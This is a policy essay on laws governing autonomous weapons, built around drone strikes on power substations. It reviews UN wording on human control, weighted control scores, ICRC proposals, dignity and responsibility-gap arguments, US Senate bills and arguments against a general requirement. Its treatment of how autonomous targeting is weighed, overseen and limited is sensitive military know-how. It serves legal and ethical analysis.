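Negotiators at the United Nations have settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the amount and timing of human involvement depend on the weapon and the situation. The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and qualifies both with an adjective similar to the British one. Including "control" matters because it ordinarily suggests some influence over what happens after activation, when judgement can end. A state that could show only a careful decision at launch would therefore have to explain why the context excused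 it from exercising control afterwards.

How much human control is appropriate depends on context, which can justify either more or less of it. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea has seconds to act and no civilians nearby, which is a fair reason for little human involvement. There is reason for much more in a strike on a substation, because its military use can end within hours and its failure can cut power to a hospital. But an army may reply that jamming is also part of the context, and that where no radio link survives, judgement before launch is the appropriate kind. Unless the rule ranks these considerations, a state that finds human control inconvenient can use that as a reason to have less of it.

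A 2026 proposal put forward "meaningful human command" as an alternative, shifting the emphasis from handling a weapon to giving it orders. Kate Devitt had developed one version in a 2023 paper, *Meaningful Human Command*. She borrowed the idea of advance directives from medicine, where patients write down what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before the operation, with time to deliberate and take advice. The weapon would later act within that directive, at a speed or over a duration that no operator could supervise. For the substation, the directive might permit a strike between 2 and 4 a.m., only while a named radar is transmitting, and never if the camera detects people in the yard.

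This describes military practice better than "control" does, since commanders rarely steer anything themselves and armies have long held them responsible for what they order. It also gives investigators a document, which helps with tracing. But the comparison with soldiers fails when the situation differs from what the order anticipated. A lieutenant who finds a repair crew and two ambulances at the substation can understand what the order was for, report back, or refuse, while the weapon can respond only to conditions that someone wrote down and that its sensors can detect. The advance directive is a more careful way to set limits before activation, but it has the same weakness.

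### Can control be scored?

Since the phrases are so elastic, it is tempting to replace them with a number. A paper of 2026 suggests scoring five components of control from 0 to 1 and adding them up, with illustrative weights of 0.25 for understanding, 0.25 for prediction, 0.30 for the power to override, 0.10 for time and 0.10 for audit:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

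A weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but that gets full marks on everything else, scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70. That looks like a respectable score, even though override has the largest weight of the five. A weapon whose operator does not understand it at all, but which is otherwise perfect, scores 0.75.

Changing the weights would not fix this. In any weighted sum, a component that is wholly missing lowers the score by its own weight, and high scores on the other components can make up for it. To make all five components indispensable, the pass mark would have to be above 1 minus the smallest weight, which is 0.90 here. Even with equal weights of 0.20, it would have to be above 0.80, and then many weapons with small defects in several components would fail too.

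Adding the scores also ignores how the components depend on each other. If the operator has an excellent override button but only half a second to use it, override scores 1, time scores 0, and the total is 0.90, even though the button is useless.

Multiplying the components instead of adding them would make the total zero whenever any component was zero. That deals with the half-second button but gives the wrong result in other cases. Many ordinary cruise missiles cannot be recalled, but it seems perverse to say that planners had no control over a strike if they studied its one target, a transformer hall, for a month. The value of an override depends on how much the weapon has left to choose and how much could change before it strikes. An override may add little control over a missile ten minutes from a fixed and well-studied target, but it may be most of the control over a drone that will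 spend an hour choosing among substations whose use is changing, so no fixed weight can be right for both.

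## The case for binding limits and human approval

The ability to override a weapon is more useful when the weapon has a lot left to choose. Lawmakers could require a person to stay in control of each strike until it ends, or they could leave the weapon very little to choose. Supporters of binding law on autonomous weapons tend to favor one of these approaches, and many want some of both.

### A person for every strike

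In a 2014 statement to the UN talks, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which a group of academics founded in 2009, set out a strict version of the demand for a human decision. It said that a commander or operator must understand the situation in the target area and be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. They must take an active part in the attack, with time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else it may harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. For an attack on a substation, the operator would need to be able to see a repair crew arrive, know that a hospital is on the same supply, and have a working radio link to call off the attack.

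The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked the ways of dividing targeting decisions between people and software. He rejects the arrangement in which software picks a target and a person approves it, because people under pressure tend to agree with the machine. He thinks giving the person only a few seconds to veto a strike is worse. In his view, human approval is not enough, and a person should choose the target after deliberating about it.

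The case for binding limits and human approval is stronger for infrastructure than for tanks, because a power station can stop being a military objective within hours, and only someone who can still stop the strike can respond to that change. An officer who misjudges a substation causes one mistaken strike, but every drone with the same faulty target profile can repeat the mistake, perhaps at forty sites before anyone has inspected the first. Scharre made this point about autonomous weapons in general in a 2016 study of their operational risks. On an electricity grid, losing several substations at once can also shut down lines and plants that nobody struck.

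Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They included weapons whose human supervision was too limited to matter, so a supervisor's veto had to work in practice. One reason they gave was that soldiers can feel compassion and hold their fire. Soldiers can also feel fear and want revenge, so this argument is weaker than the one about changing facts.

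Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found in 2012, has moved closer to the ICRC's position. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control, bans weapons that nobody can meaningfully control and weapons that target people, and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch supports the same structure, and neither organisation insists that a person trigger each explosion.

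UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and wants international law to ban them. In 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and it would regulate all the others. Read literally, the ban would cover only weapons that meet both conditions, so a drone that nobody oversees would be regulated rather than banned if its users could show that it complied with the law. In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president renewed their joint appeal for negotiations on a treaty.

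### Limits set before activation

The ICRC would bind the weapon before anyone activates it, and add supervision on top. Its leaflet for the 2026 Review Conference, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, describes this as a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The proposals, which date from 2021, are:

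- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- for all other autonomous weapons, a restriction to military objectives by nature;
- use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent;
- limits on duration, area and scale, including the number of strikes, so that a person can judge the particular attack;
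- human supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and to deactivate the weapon.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offered treaty language for two of these. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would also restrict use to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts of the UN text did. The ICRC wants this limit because other objects can become civilian again before the strike.

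Restricting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature would rule out most of the targets discussed here. City power stations, apartment blocks, road bridges and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia are not military by nature, so no autonomous weapon could select them, however good its camera. A generator inside an air base or a pontoon bridge laid by army engineers might qualify.

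The restriction to targets that are military by nature would not protect people living above a command bunker in a city, because the bunker is such a target. The rule that civilians and civilian objects must be absent would protect them, and it would also stop an autonomous weapon from hunting for a mobile radar parked among flats. A treaty with only the target restriction would leave attacks on the bunker to the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions. The working paper did not propose treaty language for the rule on absent civilians.

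Neither limit would put power stations beyond attack. If a station is a military objective and the attack is otherwise lawful, an army could still send a missile at a transformer hall that a person had chosen. This makes the ICRC's position easier to defend for infrastructure than for almost anything else. Autonomy helps most against targets that move or hide, and a power station's location is fixed and known. Having a planner choose it would require some staff time and, under jamming, a good navigation system.

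The rule is less precise when all the possible targets are within one site. Suppose a planner studies a substation, finds that all six of its transformers feed an air-defence system, and sends a drone to hit whichever one it sees best through the smoke. Because the drone makes the final selection, it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and the rule would forbid this strike just as it would forbid one in which a drone chose between two cities. A drafter could allow selection among objects that a person has already studied individually, but someone would then have to check that the person had done so.

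The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, but the proposal gives no error rate or test that would set one. Every image recogniser will meet some pictures unlike those in its training, such as a transformer under camouflage netting or a hospital cooling plant that resembles a transformer, and its answers to these are hard to predict. The ICRC leaflet says that AI increases unpredictability "exponentially", particularly when it is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is imprecise, because a trained image recogniser normally gives the same answer for the same picture.

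### Death by machine as an affront to dignity

The arguments so far concern mistakes. Some supporters of a ban would object to a weapon that never made any.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Heyns later argued that a person selected by a machine is reduced to data points and cannot even hope that another person's humanity will affect the decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related, more legal argument in 2012, that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for and against it, much as a verdict is not justice if nobody has judged the case. A machine can apply a rule but cannot judge whether the rule should apply to a particular person.

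Artillery poses a problem for both Heyns's and Asaro's arguments. Gun crews have fired at map references for more than a century without considering any particular person, and nobody under a barrage can appeal to the gunner. If that is compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why a drone that picks out one armed soldier is not. Heyns and Asaro could answer that, with artillery, a person decided to shell that place at that time. But a person also decided to launch the drone, so the disagreement is then about how specific the human decision must be. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who reviewed these arguments in 2019, concluded that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because many of the complaints apply to other weapons too.

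The dignity argument is also much weaker when the target is an object. A transformer has no dignity, and the machine did not select the people who die near it. By the Ukrainian account, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks. Heyns's point about mercy doesn't apply to such deaths, since a bomber's crew would not have known who was at the petrol station either. Asaro's point partly applies, because someone should have weighed the likely deaths before deciding that the target justified them. A commander could do that for one petrol station, but hardly for every petrol station in a region. Dignity is therefore a serious argument for the ICRC's ban on targeting people, but a minor one for its limits on infrastructure.

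### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make bad choices, and they cannot foresee everything that a learning machine will do. The officer who sent it could not control it and did not order the killing. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, whom their commanders do not fully control and who are not fully responsible themselves.

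The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable. Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer, argued in 2013 that even when no person takes part in a particular engagement, people still programmed the weapon and decided to use it. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is at fault for releasing it. Sparrow had considered a similar argument, comparing the officer to a gunner who accepts the risk that shells will go astray. He thought it fair to hold the officer responsible only as long as the machine was not really making choices of its own.

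The reply succeeds for the weapons that armies have now. A drone that compares a camera image with a stored picture of a transformer has no reasons of its own for attacking. It is closer to Sparrow's stray shell than to his aircraft, and the officer who sent it can be held responsible for that decision.

However, a commander who is answerable for a strike cannot always be convicted of a crime. The war crimes in the International Criminal Court's warrants over the Ukrainian grid require intention or knowledge, and a commander whose drone wrecks a substation that feeds only a hospital may have been careless or reckless. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic describe this legal version of the accountability gap in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they fail to prevent or punish, does not easily fill the gap, because it requires a subordinate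 to have committed a crime and a drone cannot commit one. The state would still owe reparation for an unlawful attack by its forces, but that would not make any individual criminally liable.

A law could narrow the gap by requiring militaries to name a responsible person before using the weapon and to preserve evidence of what that person knew. It would also have to give that person real control. Otherwise they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human part of a system that takes the blame when the system fails.

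### Does public conscience demand a ban?

Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause, a provision of IHL that dates from 1899. Where no treaty rule applies, it leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, and about how to determine what the public conscience dictates. Campaigners have used opinion polls as evidence of it. In an Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, conducted in 28 countries in 2020 and 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

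A newer survey gives a more mixed result. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

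The fully autonomous defence system had the least support in all nine countries surveyed. Support fell as lethal systems took over more of the decision, and fell most sharply when no human was involved. To that extent the survey supports the campaigners, since people in very different countries share a particular unease about machines that kill without human supervision.

In eight of the nine countries, people on average leaned towards finding the autonomous system appropriate, so the ratings do not show that people want a ban. The United Kingdom was the only country where the average rating fell below the middle of the scale, and only just, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

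The survey also measured principled opposition by asking, for example, whether people agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Across the six uses taken together, each extra point of this opposition went with a change of 0.01 points in support, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support. For the autonomous system alone, principled opposition predicted lower support, with a coefficient of −0.17 against 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits when all measures were put on a common scale. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind an adversary that has it.

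The wording probably matters a great deal. The Ipsos poll for the campaign asked about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves in war. The nine-country survey described a "defense system" destroying "enemy units on the battlefield", which is close to the least objectionable kind of autonomous weapon, and its designers expect that an offensive example would have met more principled opposition. Neither survey asked about a drone choosing a power station in a city. The nine-country sample also left out Ukraine, where people have the most experience of both autonomous weapons and blackouts. As far as these surveys capture the public conscience, people want humans involved in killing but have not settled on a treaty.

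### Mines and blinding lasers as precedents

The ICRC took its language for a ban on targeting people almost word for word from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which defines them as mines set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty shows that most states can agree to give up a militarily useful weapon because it kills indiscriminately. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

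But the treaty does not ban mines set off by vehicles, which its members kept under weaker rules. As a precedent, it therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people much better than restrictions on those that target objects such as transformers. The treaty has also come under strain where the threat of invasion is greatest. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the danger from Russia. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

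The ICRC cites blinding lasers as its example of acting early. In 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely, the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban has held, but armies gave up little, since they kept their laser range-finders and the lasers that dazzle sensors. A weapon built to blind people is also fairly easy to define, whereas autonomy is a function that a software update can add to a drone already in service. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons "are here" and spreading fast, so it is too late to ban them in advance as a class, though it may not be too late for weapons that select civilian infrastructure, of which there is so far one well-evidenced case.

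### The demand as a bill

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, is the most detailed attempt to write such limits into American law. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 8 June. He wanted decisions involving lethal force to remain under meaningful human control, according to Güldoğan (2026) in *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets.

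The Pentagon would have to identify a designated commander for each engagement "or class of engagements". That commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and be accountable however much the AI contributed. This directly addresses the responsibility gap, but the definition of the role weakens it. The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, which could mean a general responsible for a whole theatre of war. Such an officer is easy to name but unlikely to know what a particular substation supplies.

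The bill would require the weapon to complete its engagements within a set time and area and against a designated set of potential targets, or else stop until people had evaluated the problem. The existing Pentagon directive has similar limits on time and area, but the department can rewrite it without going to Congress, as it would have to with a statute. The bill would also require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. Without that requirement, a prosecutor would lack those records after a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

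The lost-communications rule is weaker than it looks. An uncrewed weapon that loses its link may select and engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. But operators can apparently select "general classes or specific types of targets" in advance, as well as individual targets. On that reading, an operator who had selected "transformers" before launch could let a jammed drone choose among them. Another clause may be stricter, because it requires weapons to give their operators feedback on system status in real time or near-real time, which a drone built without an antenna could not do. A weapon that loses its link might therefore comply with the bill, while one that never had a link would not.

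The bill mentions infrastructure in a provision on defensive weapons. Supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden attack are normally exempt from senior review. They would lose that exemption if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or "essential civilian infrastructure", and reviewers would have to certify that the systems could tell military targets from civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. An offensive weapon designed to find and attack power stations would need senior review anyway, but the bill would not forbid it. Mines, cyber weapons and software that only identifies potential targets are exempt from most of the requirements.

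S. 4697 thus requires neither a human decision on every strike nor a restriction to military objectives by nature. Its strictest provision would require the secretary of defense to review every covered weapon already in use within 180 days of the law's taking effect, and to immediately stop using any that he could not certify as compliant. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it and has had no recorded action since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

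Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had gone further on human approval in March. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes her AI Guardrails Act as barring autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorisation. The secretary could still waive the limit by demonstrating "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine. Another bill, from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

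### What the Senate panel approved

The rules with a real chance of becoming law are milder. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, which contains a framework for autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework, though it is based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also includes much of a separate proposal by Mark Kelly of Arizona to ensure that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

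The framework would put the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and, for the first time, spell out some of what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The framework would also make the Pentagon's existing senior review a legal requirement, create a repository of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also gives a central role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

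The effect of the supervision requirement would depend on its qualifiers. A bill before the U.S. Congress whose wording matches these rules would require supervision and intervention "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase nearly makes the requirement optional. If engineers build a drone with no radio so that nobody can jam it, they can say that supervision is not appropriate given its design. The ICRC would instead require engineers to change the design if nobody can supervise the weapon. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also judged that the Senate's proposals left important gaps in civilian protection.

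Even these rules are not yet law. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. In early December the talks were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering attaching the bill to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. It was still unclear whether the autonomous weapons rules would survive. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January, both versions expire and the work starts again under Democratic majorities. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the framework, is in line to chair the Senate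 committee.

### When a supplier refuses

While Congress debated limits, the AI supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to impose its own. It objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens and for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Unlike the objections of Heyns and Asaro, this one is about performance and could cease to apply if models improved.

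The government then moved to terminate some of the company's contracts, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The lost Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, in California and Washington, alleging unlawful retaliation. In June, while both cases continued, MeriTalk reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation.

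Other companies have moved towards military work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military use from its policies. According to the wording OpenAI published, its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that strike without human approval or supervision, that restriction may rarely apply unless Congress requires human control by law.

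Autonomous weapons could still strike power stations even if every large AI company refused to help. Large language models might help plan a campaign or assign targets to a swarm, but a small image-recognition program is enough to recognise an electrical transformer. Anyone can download such a program and run it on a commercial module like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

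## The case against a general requirement

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye all resist a new general requirement for human control, though to varying degrees. Their officials and several scholars make four arguments: existing law already binds whoever launches the weapon, people are too slow for some engagements, machines may harm fewer civilians than frightened or tired soldiers do, and a state that accepts the requirement may lose to one that does not. Some governments also doubt that the rule would restrain the states they fear most, because anyone can download an image-recognition program.

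### The law already binds whoever launches the weapon

Israel makes the legal argument most plainly. When the UN Secretary-General asked states for their views in 2024, Israel called existing law "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of lethal autonomous weapons. It added that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons, and that such control is "not an end in and of itself". On this view, an officer who sends a drone with no radio link against a substation acts unlawfully if they fail to verify the target or expect excessive harm, but not merely because they cannot recall the drone.

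The United States agreed in its 2024 submission that IHL already provides the applicable rules. The commander judges proportionality before using a drone, as with an artillery shell. Schmitt had argued similarly in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, pointing out that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a tank battle in an empty desert. That is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's proposals would also allow a supervised weapon to attack tanks there.

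The United States has objected to the word "control" on the grounds that an operator who approves strikes by reflex has control over the weapon but exercises little judgement. Conversely, software can carry out a pilot's intent while the pilot lacks control. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want, and hands it back once the danger has passed. Roff and Moyes would agree about the reflexive operator, which is why they asked for *meaningful* control. By 2025 the United States was dismissing that phrase as a political slogan. In March 2026 its negotiators proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

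Russia's position is less consistent. In 2021 it called existing regulation sufficient, and in a 2024 document it objected that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law. Yet the same document also calls for an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to deactivate the weapon. It defines lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned "technical means other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. A drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance, in which case the drones in Zaporizhzhia would not be autonomous weapons under this definition.

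Türkiye mainly wants to avoid new obligations. On the last day of the September 2026 talks, its delegate said that references to control and judgement in the draft "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. A year earlier, Türkiye told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted "meaningful human control" to guide military AI. It can hold both positions if human control is a principle that each state applies for itself.

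India objects least to human involvement itself. India (2025) questioned "context-appropriate" human control because the term was new, and noted that states had already agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. It has also said it could support a politically binding instrument, which would commit governments without creating treaty law.

All five are right that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and supporters of a treaty agree. States disagree about whether it is specific enough. In the United Nations report that collected states' views in 2024, Britain saw "no gap" in how the law applies to autonomy, while Finland and Ireland wanted new rules to clarify the existing ones. Sri Lanka, like Israel, observed that present law does not specifically require human control. Israel does not consider this a defect, but Sri Lanka does and concluded that states should negotiate a treaty.

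The United States opposes a treaty, but it wants states to go beyond reaffirming that IHL applies and to spell out how. It proposed draft articles with six allies in 2023, and Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the sponsors by 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Under one article, anyone who relies on a weapon to select targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is. No existing treaty contains this test, and it would help an officer more than a reminder that civilians are protected.

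Officers need more specific guidance on attacking substations than international humanitarian law (IHL) provides. IHL forbids attacks on civilian objects, but it does not set a maximum error rate for image recognition or specify whether a weapon must be stoppable. Two conscientious officers could reach opposite conclusions when applying the same articles to a drone that will spend an hour choosing among transformers.

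Defenders of existing law can reply that it has always worked this way, that it sets no number for "excessive" harm either, and that detailed technical rules go out of date. But states have set numerical limits before for a weapon that acts after its user has left. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. States agreed to these limits even though distinction and proportionality already applied to those mines. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye have all joined the protocol, so they cannot easily object in principle to adding specific limits to general law.

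The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), but they did not think repeating existing law was enough. They wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards gradually, through weapon reviews, published policies and shared good practice. This approach could work well for a technology that changes every few months. But it depends on other states being able to see the standards in use, and the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed.

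### People are too slow

A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile reaches the ship in about 90 seconds, and at 700 metres a second in about 40. An automatic gun with a range of two kilometres has between three and seven seconds to hit it, which is too little time for any crew to find, confirm and approve each target.

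Large numbers of incoming weapons cause the same difficulty as fast ones. If forty drones arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving all of them takes almost seven minutes. The United States relies on examples like these, including the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and expects more of them as engineers improve the software.

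This objection is decisive against a rule requiring human approval of every shot, but much weaker against the limits that most supporters of a treaty want. Most such guns could stay in service under the ICRC's proposals, because their targets are military by nature and a sailor can switch the guns off.

Moving targets on land or at sea are a harder case. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a drone that has to wait for human approval may lose it. The Lieber Institute's analysis gives the example of an American destroyer in the Red Sea that launches a loitering munition at a suspicious vessel. Software identifies and tracks the vessel, but the operator still authorises the strike. The analysis uses this example to illustrate the need for flexibility, but the example also suggests that human approval is often fast enough against a boat.

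Power stations don't move, and a Shahed-type drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs five hours to reach one 900 kilometres away, so a person's decision takes up very little of the time. Choosing many targets need not be slow either. If an air force plans to attack 100 substations and its staff need two hours to study each, the work takes 200 hours, or a week for five people. Two hours might well be too little to trace what each substation supplies, but then the planners need more time, and having the drone select targets would not provide the missing information.

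Some strikes on infrastructure are urgent. A bridge may be worth destroying only during the twenty minutes when an armoured column is crossing it. A commander could choose the bridge days earlier and send a drone to circle nearby until its camera detected tanks. The need for speed is a good reason to let the drone time its own attack, although it would also have to detect any civilian vehicles, such as a bus, among the tanks.

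The American draft articles fit this pattern fairly well. A ship's gun performs well against missiles, has few alternatives and faces an urgent threat. When a drone chooses among power stations, its performance is uncertain, the strike is not urgent, and the obvious alternative is to fire a missile at a building that someone has studied. A lawyer could therefore use the American test to argue that a person should choose which power station to strike.

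### Machines may harm fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army funded, made the best-known version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It also does not act from fear or revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. Arkin contrasted robots with the American troops in Iraq whom the army surveyed in 2006. Fewer than half of those troops agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported having mistreated them.

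He also noted that people under stress fit evidence to what they expect. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

Arkin's remedy was an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed strike against coded rules and blocks any that would break them. In one simulated test, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because the site was protected. Blocking strikes on a mapped site is much easier than working out whom a transformer supplies. Arkin wanted armed robots used only in narrow missions, and only if they complied with the law better than soldiers. He supported a moratorium until they met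 that standard.

Schmitt drew the stronger legal conclusion that the duty of precaution could oblige an attacker to use an autonomous weapon, where feasible, if it would achieve the same military result with less harm to civilians. Anderson and Waxman added that banning such a weapon might lead to more civilian deaths. India makes the milder claim that emerging technologies could improve compliance with IHL.

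The United States argues that software can combine sensor data to identify a target and then aim at a particular point on it, so a smaller warhead is enough. It also argues that a remotely operated or autonomous weapon can wait for more information when a crew in danger would have to fire. Russia adds that machines avoid errors arising from an operator's "mental or physical state, moral, religious, and ethical attitudes", though Human Rights Watch counts a soldier's moral attitudes as a safeguard.

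Much of the benefit of autonomy comes from accurate guidance, which a rule requiring a person to choose the target would still allow. Bondar reported in 2025 that last-mile autonomy raised drones' success rates in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures measure how often drones hit targets that a person had chosen.

Missile defence systems have a good record, but not a perfect one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, and a Pentagon advisory board judged that they had destroyed eight and probably the ninth. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The United States describes the use of such systems over decades as free of legal controversy, but that claim does not cover fatal mistakes like these.

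Recognising objects on the ground has proved harder, at least in older tests. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for the Pentagon's Maven software, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Recognition software has improved since then, so these figures are not conclusive for current weapons, but they show how much accuracy can vary with the weather.

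Functional Map of the World, a civilian dataset published in 2018, is more relevant to infrastructure. It contains about a million satellite images and tests whether software can identify what a site is used for, with categories that include hospitals and electrical substations. But a substation has the same label whatever it supplies, so high accuracy on this test would not show that software could identify a dual-use building as a military objective.

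To measure that, testers would need substations whose customers they knew hour by hour. They could give the same intelligence to software and to experienced planners, then compare how often each wrongly approved an attack. Results from tanks in open country are a poor substitute, partly because military objectives are much rarer among city buildings. Suppose the enemy is using 20 of 1,000 buildings, and software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It finds 19 of the 20, but it also marks 49 of the 980 civilian buildings:

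civilian share of marked buildings = 49 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 72 per cent

A human analyst with the same error rates would do just as badly. But an analyst can treat the first result as a reason to look further, while a weapon built to strike every match would attack all 68.

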